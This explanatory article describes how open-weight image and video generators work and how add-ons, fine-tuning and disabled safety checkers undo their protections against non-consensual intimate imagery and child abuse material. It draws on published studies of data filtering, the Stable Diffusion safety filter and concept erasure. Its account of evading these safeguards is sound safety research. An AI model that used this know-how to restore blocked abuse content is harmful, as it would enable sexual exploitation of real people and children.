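# How add-ons undo the safeguards of open-weight image and video generators

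## The parts of an open-weight image generator and where add-ons attach

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. In an open-weight generator, the trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can download, run and change them. The best-known example, Stable Diffusion, came out in August 2022. It was a joint project of the university research group CompVis, the company Stability AI and the dataset organisation LAION.

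People rarely use an open-weight image generator exactly as its developer released it. Hobbyists, artists and companies have built many add-ons for each base model, which is the generator as first released. An add-on is a separate file or an extra kind of input that changes what the model produces. Most add-ons have ordinary uses, such as making every picture in one painter's style, keeping a comic character's face the same from panel to panel, or making an image follow a designer's layout.

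Other add-ons restore abilities that the developer tried to block. Discussion of these add-ons is mostly about two kinds of abuse, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). For image generators, NCII means sexual images of a real person made without that person's consent. CSAM includes material produced by a generator. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts AI-generated CSAM as part of AI-generated NCII, but keeping the terms separate is clearer because consent is irrelevant when the person shown is a child. The same paper cites figures from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose tip line received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These figures also include other forms of child exploitation, such as grooming guides.

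Whether a safeguard survives an add-on depends a good deal on where in the generator each of them sits.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. "Diffusion" refers to how developers train it. They add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict that noise. A network that can predict noise can also help remove it, and repeating this many times can turn pure noise into a picture.

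Latent diffusion models generate pictures in compressed form. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because diffusion on raw pixels took too much computation. Training the strongest pixel-based models of the time often took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and producing 50,000 samples took about five days on a newer A100. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position (16,384 numbers). The computationally heavy, repeated steps of diffusion then run on this smaller grid.

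Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) follows one prompt, "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", through the whole process. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and maintains Diffusers, a widely used software library for running them.

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The text encoder takes in these embeddings and returns a table of 77 rows and 768 columns, with one row per token and padding if the prompt is short. Stable Diffusion's developers took this encoder, already trained, from CLIP, an earlier model trained to match images with captions.

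Next the program fills a 64 by 64 latent with random noise and passes it to the denoiser, along with the text table and the current step number. The 2022 denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between the two halves to preserve detail. The U-Net predicts the noise, and a scheduler, a fixed rule with no trained weights, uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. The program repeats the prediction and cleanup about 50 times. When Hugging Face cut the number of steps to 15, the astronaut and horse stayed in the same places, but the suit and the shape of the horse were visibly worse.

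During training, the denoiser's weights $\theta$ change so as to make this error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the developers added, $z_t$ is the resulting noisy latent, $t$ is the step, which sets the amount of noise, $c$ is the table from the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the denoiser's prediction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pictures, captions, steps and draws of noise.

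The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a kind of layer that recurs throughout the U-Net. In the notation of Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, lightly simplified, each such layer computes

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = ZW_q,\quad K = cW_k,\quad V = cW_v$$

$Z$ holds the denoiser's working features, with one row for each grid position, and $c$ is again the text table, with one row for each token. The trained weight matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn the positions into queries $Q$ and the tokens into keys $K$ and values $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$, where $\top$ swaps the rows and columns of $K$, gives every position a score for every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights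 that add up to 1, and each row of the output $Z'$ is the sum of the tokens' values multiplied by that position's weights.

Suppose one position in the grid has a score of 2 for "horse" and 0 for "astronaut", and ignore the other tokens. The shares are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so that patch of the picture is guided mostly by "horse". In this design, the prompt affects the picture only through this attention step. Anyone who alters $W_k$ and $W_v$, or adds a second pair beside them, therefore changes what a prompt can do.

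Cross-attention alone tends to follow a prompt rather loosely, and generators therefore add a second device, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

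Here $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction without it, $s$ is the guidance scale, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the result that goes to the scheduler. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, which equals $s - 1$.) At $s = 1$ the prediction without the prompt cancels out, so there is no guidance. Stable Diffusion's usual setting is 7.5. If the two predictions for some number in the latent are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the program uses $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that a higher scale makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. The denoiser can work without a prompt only because its developers left out some of the captions during training, 10 per cent of them in the later versions of Stable Diffusion 1.

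A user can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the formula in this form, where the same arithmetic pushes the picture away from whatever the negative prompt describes, such as blur.

After the last step, the decoder expands the finished latent into a 512 by 512 pixel image. In the 2022 release, a separate classifier called the safety checker then screened each image and replaced those it flagged as explicit with a black rectangle.

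### Weights and running code

A downloaded model is a set of files that do nothing until a program loads them. The page for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* lists separate folders for the text encoder, the tokenizer that splits up prompts, the U-Net, the autoencoder, the scheduler, the safety checker and a feature extractor, plus a small index file. According to Hugging Face, such folders hold a component's weights, its configuration, or both. The code that draws the noise, runs the loop and applies the guidance formula is in the Diffusers library, which is a separate download. Other people have written programs that run the same weights.

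Some safeguards are in the model's weights, and others are in the program that runs it. The denoiser's weights determine what it can draw, and those weights depend on its training pictures. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the training set "contains adult material" and that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before anyone uses it in a product. To remove the ability to draw such material from the weights, a developer has to train on different pictures or alter the weights afterwards, which is called concept erasure. A prompt filter is part of the program's code, as is a negative prompt that the program adds by default.

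The folder list shows that the safety checker is a separate component alongside the denoiser, although Hugging Face's 2022 post described it as a content filter "built inside the model". The checker has its own trained weights, separate from the denoiser's, and has an effect only if the program passes pictures to it. Kamachee and colleagues point out that people who downloaded the system could trivially switch it off.

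Safeguards in the program are easier to remove than those in the weights, because changing a program takes no training pictures and hardly any computing power. Changing weights takes some of each, though often not much.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 four months before Stable Diffusion came out. It filtered the training pictures and checked prompts and outputs. Unlike Stable Diffusion's weights and program, DALL-E 2's stayed on the company's own servers, and OpenAI could suspend accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people at scale. This doesn't prove that nobody did, and the two systems differed in other ways, but it fits the view that control over the running program matters a lot.

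### Where add-ons attach

Five kinds of add-on enter the pipeline at five different points:

- **The word embeddings.** Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, use three to five pictures of an object or style to find an embedding for a made-up word, and leave the model's weights as they were.
- **The weights.** A LoRA file holds small matrices that the program adds to the frozen weights of the base model, a method that *LoRA* (2021) first proposed for language models.
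- **Cross-attention.** IP-Adapter, the work of Ye and colleagues, gives each cross-attention layer a second pair of key and value matrices for the features of a picture, so that the picture serves as a prompt alongside the words.
- **Beside the denoiser.** Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present ControlNet, a trained copy of part of the denoiser that reads a pose, outline or depth map and feeds its results into the locked original.
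- **The starting point.** Image-to-image generation, in the form that Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, describe, begins from an existing picture with some noise added instead of from pure noise.

Image-to-image needs no training. Learned words, IP-Adapter and ControlNet are all trained with the noise-prediction error given above, and differ mainly in which parameters change while the rest stay fixed. Training a learned word changes one embedding, while training IP-Adapter changes about 22 million parameters, a small number compared with the generator's. DreamBooth, which reached Stable Diffusion users in September 2022, trains the whole model further on three to five reference pictures, producing a complete new set of weights.

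Users can also combine add-ons. Ye and colleagues report that an IP-Adapter trained on one base model works with other models fine-tuned from the same base, and with ControlNet. A user might load a LoRA for a watercolour style, a reference picture of a lighthouse and an outline for the composition in one run. The developer of the base model will not have tested that combination, and could test only a small fraction of the possible ones.

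All five attachment points come before the safety checker, so a checker that is still running checks a picture made with add-ons just as it checks any other. A safeguard inside the denoiser's weights is weaker, because an add-on can change the calculation the safeguard relies on or supply information by a route its designers did not consider.

### Newer image and video models

The 2022 design is still the easiest to learn from, and most research on add-ons used it, but the leading models now use different designs. The review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes the change from the U-Net to the diffusion transformer, which does the same denoising with the kind of network that language models use. In some of these models, including Stable Diffusion 3, text and image share one attention layer, so an adapter has no separate cross-attention layer to copy. Others drop the latent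 stage and work directly on pixels (*Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, 2026).

For safeguards, the bigger change is probably that base models now routinely accept pictures as input. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an open-weight model from October 2026 with 5.6 billion parameters, generates pictures from text, edits existing ones and takes up to ten reference images. Users can also draw boxes to show where things should go. In 2023, users needed an IP-Adapter and a ControlNet to get roughly these abilities. The release includes a version meant for fine-tuning and a faster one that needs fewer denoising steps. The company's July press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3, A New Multimodal Frontier Model* (2026), describes the wider FLUX 3 family as jointly trained on images, video, audio and action prediction.

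Video models denoise many frames together, and many can start from a single photograph. On 8 October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose open-weight video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and identified ten popular families. On Civitai, a large site for sharing models and add-ons, one of these families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for over 90 per cent of the videos they could match to a family. The share was about the same for explicit and non-explicit videos. Because use is so concentrated, one developer's decisions before release can affect most of the videos people make.

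### Who can see and change what

The base-model developer has the most influence before release and very little afterwards. It picks the training pictures, decides whether to erase anything, and chooses what to publish. Black Forest Labs offers Image Klein as a download and through its own servers. It can inspect and refuse requests on its servers, but it cannot monitor, recall or repair a copy on someone's home computer. A safer new version helps only to the extent that people switch to it.

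The maker of an add-on starts from the published weights and does not technically need the developer's permission. Often only the maker knows which pictures the add-on was trained on. The maker can revise the file or take it down, but cannot see what people do with copies they have already downloaded.

Hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face can inspect an uploaded file, its name, its description, its sample pictures and its download count. If a site trains or runs models on its own machines, it also handles the training pictures, prompts and outputs. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA files with its service in 2024. A host can refuse or remove a file and ban an account, but it can't remove copies stored elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues drew some of their data from a website that exists to keep Civitai's models available if moderators remove them.

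People who build interfaces and apps decide which base model runs, with which add-ons and behind which filters. Many are ordinary software companies. movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) lists Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the firms that build on FLUX models. Others run "nudifier" services, which use similar components to make NCII for customers with no technical skill. If an app runs on its builder's servers, the builder can see every prompt, source photograph and output, and can block any of them. The builder normally sees none of this when the program runs on the user's own computer.

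These roles overlap. Kamachee and colleagues draw the chain with a loop because people modify a model and upload the result, which others then download and modify again. They regard developers and hosting sites as the critical bottlenecks.

What users can do depends on where the model runs. A phone app gives them a text box and whatever else the builder allows. Someone who runs the model at home can read and change every file and every line of the program, and can decide whether to load any safety checker included in the download. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle, since Black Forest Labs says suitable versions of Image Klein run on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory.

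## Output filters, licence terms and filtered training data

The first Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker and a licence that forbade certain uses. Three months later, for version 2.0, Stability AI also removed explicit pictures from the training data. A user can delete the checker and ignore the licence, but has to train the model further to add what the filtering removed.

### The safety checker

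The checker examines the finished picture without using the prompt. Its code was public but undocumented, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues read the code for version 1.4 to find out how it worked (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

It relies on CLIP, the source of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. CLIP also has an encoder for pictures, and its training gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The checker passes the finished picture through the image encoder, which returns a list of numbers $v$. It then compares $v$ with 17 stored lists, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each of which is CLIP's embedding of a forbidden word or phrase. The measure is cosine similarity:

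$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

The value of $\cos(v, c_i)$ is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold $\tau_i$, and the checker blacks out the picture if $\cos(v, c_i) > \tau_i$ for any of them. If a picture comes close to any of three additional "special care" concepts, the checker lowers the thresholds for the 17 and so blocks more.

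The release contained the stored numbers but not the words they represent. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit list. Rando and colleagues searched for the words by running a list of candidates through CLIP's text encoder and looking for matching embeddings, much as attackers recover weak passwords from their scrambled forms. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 refer to nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts all describe children.

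Nothing on the list covers violence or gore, and violent pictures passed the check, including some of children. Stable Diffusion also put no limits on realistic pictures of real people. The checker may block a picture of a celebrity for being explicit, but it has no information about who the person is or whether they consented.

The checker also makes mistakes on the subject it does cover, because a single embedding summarises the whole picture. Suppose the same kind of checker blocked lighthouses, with a threshold of 0.25. A close-up of a lighthouse might score 0.30 and be blacked out. A crowded harbour with a lighthouse in one corner might score 0.20 and get through, because the embedding mostly captures boats and water. Rando and colleagues found this weakness with explicit content. They also found false alarms. CLIP places pictures of Donald Trump near one of the stored concepts, and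 the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of him jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when they used Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" in the same prompt.

A better classifier would fix some of this, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer could still switch the classifier off without an add-on.

The same kind of classifier is much more useful on a company's server, because customers receive only the pictures the server sends back. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that, according to tests by the contractor Cinder, ordinary moderation of this sort could remove nearly all the remaining failures in its FLUX.2 image models. This helps only if the operator wants the filter, and someone who builds a nudifier service also controls a server and can leave the filter out.

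### Licence terms

The Stable Diffusion 1.x licence allows free use except for a list of forbidden purposes. Many later models have similar licences, but explicit bans on NCII are far from standard. Kamachee and colleagues checked the licences of the ten popular video-model families they had identified and found that five mention NCII. The licences of Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera each have two sections on it. Those of HunyuanVideo, Cosmos and AnimateDiff-Lightning have a sentence or a bullet point or two. The licences of Wan 2.x, LTX-Video, SeedVR2, CogVideoX and Mochi 1 don't mention it, although a general ban on unlawful use could still cover NCII wherever it is a crime.

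Black Forest Labs' licences for its most capable open-weight models prohibit unlawful use and require people who run the models to use filters, which the company supplies. A non-commercial licence covers the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 [klein]. The European Open Source AI Index lists FLUX.2 [dev] as a "gated" model on Hugging Face, which means people need to get access before they can download it.

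The 4-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 [klein] instead come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that has no list of forbidden uses and doesn't require a filter. Black Forest Labs expects the [klein] models, its lightest, to be the most widely used on people's own machines, so some of the models that home users are most likely to run have no filter requirement. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes under a different licence, the FLUX Kommunity License.

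Black Forest Labs calls its licences enforceable, while Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable. Both can be right, because enforcement depends on who breaks the terms. A website or company that misuses a model in public can be identified and contacted, and Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to such businesses and follows them up. When a person at home breaks the terms, for example by skipping a required filter, the developer never learns of it.

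The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter the worst users. Photorealistic CSAM of real children is already a crime in many countries, and someone prepared to make it is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections on NCII, yet the model was among those mentioned disproportionately often in explicit Reddit forums. However, ten model families are too few to isolate the effect of a licence.

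### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2

Rando and colleagues argued in their October 2022 paper that carefully selecting training pictures would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI tried this approach in November 2022.

Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web that contained explicit material and, as a 2023 investigation found, CSAM. For version 2.0, Stability AI used LAION's own classifier to remove pictures rated as adult. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the decision as protection against child abuse, since a model trained on both pictures of children and explicit pictures can combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as writing, "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (not safe for work).

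The developers' model card for version 2.1, which Microsoft reproduces in its model catalogue, describes the filter as a way to "partially mitigate" the problem. Researchers later got explicit pictures out of the 2.x models.

Kamachee and colleagues then looked at what people on Civitai had done with three generations of Stable Diffusion. SDXL, the third, came out in July 2023. The last row of this table is one of the two rows above it divided by the other.

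| On Civitai | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image hits for three explicit search terms | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models (implied) | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues call this an empirical success for data filtering, though they allow that changes in architecture or community taste may have contributed. That caveat deserves more weight than they give it, because few people built anything on 2.x. Between 1.x and 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200, but the number of other models also fell, by a factor of about 80. If sexual models had declined only as much as other models, there would have been about 460 of them instead of 186. The drop specific to sexual content is therefore a factor of about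 2.5, which is real but far smaller than the raw counts suggest.

People avoided Stable Diffusion 2.x partly because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, swapping OpenAI's CLIP for OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, noted that many old prompt tricks no longer worked, such as adding the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski to get good fantasy art. Mostaque said that OpenAI's training data had been full of celebrities and artists and that LAION's was not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, attributes the loss of explicit pictures to the cleaning of the data, and the loss of artists and celebrities to the new version's encoding.

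The encoder also makes the ratio harder to interpret. A model that draws celebrities badly is less useful for making NCII of them, so the encoder could account for some of the drop in sexual models.

The filter caused some, but not all, of Stable Diffusion 2.0's general unpopularity. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admits that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2.1, released only weeks later, had a looser filter that still removed adult content but threw out fewer harmless pictures by mistake. Some users also said they had given up on 2.0 because it could not make explicit pictures.

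The SDXL column is weaker evidence than it seems. Stability AI's technical report for SDXL gave no details about explicit training pictures. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had resumed using them, but they base this partly on the rise in explicit use, which the training data is supposed to explain.

The Civitai counts suggest that people who wanted to make explicit material mostly passed over a filtered model while an unfiltered one was available. They don't show what those people would have done if every good model had been filtered. Mostaque never thought of the removal as permanent. He told critics that they could fine-tune explicit content back in, and compared the base model to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked.

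### Filtering under controlled conditions

To isolate the effect of the training data, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model several times and changed only the pictures. (Friedrich is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing power.) They started with 7.94 million synthetic pictures, of which a classifier had flagged 1.2 per cent as unsafe. They removed the flagged pictures for one version and added duplicates of them for others. Each model made 10,000 pictures, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to provoke unsafe results.

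With no flagged pictures in the training data, 16.6 per cent of the output was unsafe. This rose to 20.6 per cent when flagged pictures made up 1.2 per cent of the training data, their original share, then to 25.5 per cent at a 5 per cent share and 26.4 per cent at 9.6 per cent. Sexual content and nudity changed most. On harmless prompts, about 1 per cent of pictures were unsafe whatever the training data, and filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality.

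Unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe pictures in the training data rather than their number. With the same 96,000 flagged pictures, 20.6 per cent of the output was unsafe when they were among eight million pictures and 26.2 per cent when they were among one million.

Filtering the training data reduces unsafe output but leaves much of it. A single classifier can miss unsafe pictures, but even when Friedrich and colleagues discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6 per cent. They conclude that the model can put together unsafe scenes from pictures that are each safe. Their definition of "unsafe" includes weapons, hate and disasters as well as sex, and they stress that the rates do not measure NCII or CSAM.

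They also changed the text encoder while keeping the filtered data fixed. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7 per cent unsafe output, and SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe meanings, gave 9.6 per cent. Switching encoders changed the rate of unsafe output more than filtering the data did with either encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP, not SafeCLIP, so this doesn't prove that its new encoder made it safer. But it shows that an encoder can have an effect this large, and Stability AI changed its encoder and its data at the same time.

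### Filtering out children

Developers facing Mostaque's choice between "the kids" and "the NSFW" can also remove pictures of children from their training data. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend keeping such pictures out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Removing only known CSAM is not enough, because a model may combine children and adult sexual content even if it has only seen them separately.

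Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering pictures of children out of training data works as a defence. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9 per cent of the pictures with children, but also flagged 35 per cent of those without. In a collection of billions, missing 6.1 per cent of the pictures of children leaves millions of them in place.

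For legal and ethical reasons they could not test CSAM itself, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like the real target, it combines two concepts. They trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design from scratch on two datasets, with and without the filter, and paid people to judge whether the resulting pictures showed a child wearing glasses. If one attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is the smallest $n$ for which

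$$1 - (1 - r)^n \geq 0.95$$

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of 22 to 24 per cent per picture. That was only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed, and it is no obstacle for someone who can generate a picture in seconds. However, raters judged the children to be seven to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models.

Creţu and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which took less than an hour on one graphics card. Afterwards, the model trained on the smaller dataset needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model trained on the larger dataset needed no extra attempts. Much of the age difference also disappeared. When they adapted models to reproduce one particular child, filtering made no significant difference from the start.

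The researchers also tested a concept that could not have been in the training data, because the filter might have missed some pictures and fine-tuning might only have revived what the model learned from them. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt produced it. After they trained a LoRA on pictures from a web search, 87 out of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for kitten, which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. Once they had trained the text encoder as well as the denoiser, 85 out of 100 attempts succeeded.

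Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives closed models a little protection and open-weight models none. The evidence on open-weight models is good but incomplete. The models tested were much smaller than commercial ones, and a child wearing glasses, like a cartoon cat, is a simpler target than CSAM, which may involve poses and bodies that the test didn't cover. The results show that people can easily restore a missing concept, but some concepts may be harder to restore than others.

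Filtering also had side effects. Models trained on data with children filtered out drew mothers as older, and on one of the datasets they were worse at generating playgrounds.

Kamachee and colleagues cite this study and accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model explicit content. They still count filtering as a substantial barrier, because somebody has to do the fine-tuning before the misuse can start. The two papers differ over how much that extra work matters. It may matter a good deal for a single person starting from nothing, especially since many of those who make NCII are teenagers with few skills. But once one person has trained the add-on and uploaded it, everyone else needs only to download a file, and the only barrier left is whatever restrictions the hosting site imposes.

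### What developers say they do

Alibaba says it filtered the training data for Wan 2.1, one of the video models that people use most for explicit material. The technical report covers this in one sentence, which states that Alibaba scored all the data for explicit content and filtered out what was inappropriate. The report gives no threshold, amount removed or test of the result. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details but got no answer. They take Wan's popularity as a sign that the filter was weak. This is plausible, but Wan is also the favourite for ordinary videos, and add-ons could have supplied what the filter removed. Without the details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter was weak or people later undid its effect.

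The other nine developers disclosed just as little. Besides Alibaba, only CogVideoX's developer reported anything about data filtering. It said by email that it had filtered its data and tested for explicit output, but didn't specify how. The report on Nvidia's Cosmos has a passage on tests for sexual content and CSAM. Stability AI's Stable Virtual Camera, from 2025, has licence terms but no reported filtering or testing. None of the ten developers reported any training to suppress explicit content after the main training run, and none described a staged release, in which a developer watches how people use a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten for comment, and only CogVideoX's developer replied. The researchers read only English-language reports, so they may have missed something in Chinese.

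A developer that reports no safeguards may still have used some. Friedrich and colleagues ran their test prompts on 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the unsafe share of the output rose by about six percentage points a year. The share containing nudity, however, stayed flat, which would make sense if developers had been filtering for nudity and little else.

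Black Forest Labs says much more than the others. It filters its training data for several kinds of nude and pornographic material and for known CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against online child abuse material, helps with the CSAM filtering. IWF (2025) announced the company as a member in March 2025. After the main training, the company fine-tunes its models several times to suppress certain concepts, an approach related to concept erasure. It also released FLUX 3 in stages, though safety may not have been the reason. Black Forest Labs (2026) says the model reached the EU market on 16 July 2026. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced early access a week later, and the downloadable Image Klein followed in October.

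Outsiders still can't check the filtering. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes the data in general terms, as a proprietary mix that the company takes steps to filter for harmful and illegal content. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev].

Before releasing the five FLUX.2 models, their developer hired Cinder to attack them with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with pictures attached, and had people flag output that might be NCII or CSAM. By the company's count, the models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The company commissioned and published these results itself, and its chart gives each model's failure rate only relative to the worst one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often any model failed.

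It also reports that fine-tuning after the main training cut failures by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints, which had already been trained on filtered data. Most of the measured safety therefore seems to come from suppression during fine-tuning rather than from the filter.

It therefore matters whether the suppression survives an add-on, but Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's evaluation "could not directly measure" robustness to fine-tuning or LoRA files. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. None of the ten video developers reported tests under fine-tuning either, although some developers of open-weight language models already run them.

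Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers had rated entirely safe, and every model became less safe. Of the models trained on the full dataset, the one with no unsafe training pictures changed the most, from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent unsafe output. It remained safer than the others, but its lead over the model with the most unsafe training data shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. They suspect that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures, including unsafe ones. If so, an add-on for a painter's style or sharper photographs could unintentionally weaken a safeguard, and a developer that tests only the base model would not notice.

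## Erasing a concept from a trained model

Refiltering the training data means retraining the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 GPU-hours, and that the model still generated nudity. When two versions were given the 4,703 user prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) test set, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

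Few developers can afford to retrain a model from scratch when they discover a problem after training, and users can easily switch off a filter in the software that runs it. Changing the finished weights seemed to avoid both difficulties because it is cheap and puts the safeguard inside the file that people download. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later tests, some by the same researchers, showed that it could be.

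### ESD: training the model to steer away

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no training pictures, only the name of the concept. Suppose a developer wants to remove Van Gogh's style. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser and trains a second copy. The second copy starts a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Training moves the second copy's prediction towards this target:

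$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights being trained and $\theta^*$ are the frozen originals. As before, $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $t$ is the step. The text table for "Van Gogh" is $c$, the empty prompt is $\varnothing$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The training error is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

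The bracket holds the difference that the name makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this difference, but ESD trains the model to subtract it, which in effect builds a negative prompt into the weights. If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.1. Suppose someone later types "Van Gogh" at the usual guidance scale of 7.5, and the prediction for the empty prompt is still 0.2. The program computes $0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.1 - 0.2) = -0.55$, whereas the original model gave 0.95.

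The result depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the concept's name, and it suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase nudity and objects.

LPIPS scores how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. When ESD-x erased Van Gogh's style, pictures in that style scored 0.35 against the same pictures made before the erasure. Pictures in other artists' styles scored 0.23, which is a lot for styles the erasure wasn't meant to affect.

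They also tested imitations of five modern artists and art series by asking 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Real works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. After ESD-x removed an artist, imitations of that artist averaged 1.12, while imitations of artists it had not removed averaged 2.92.

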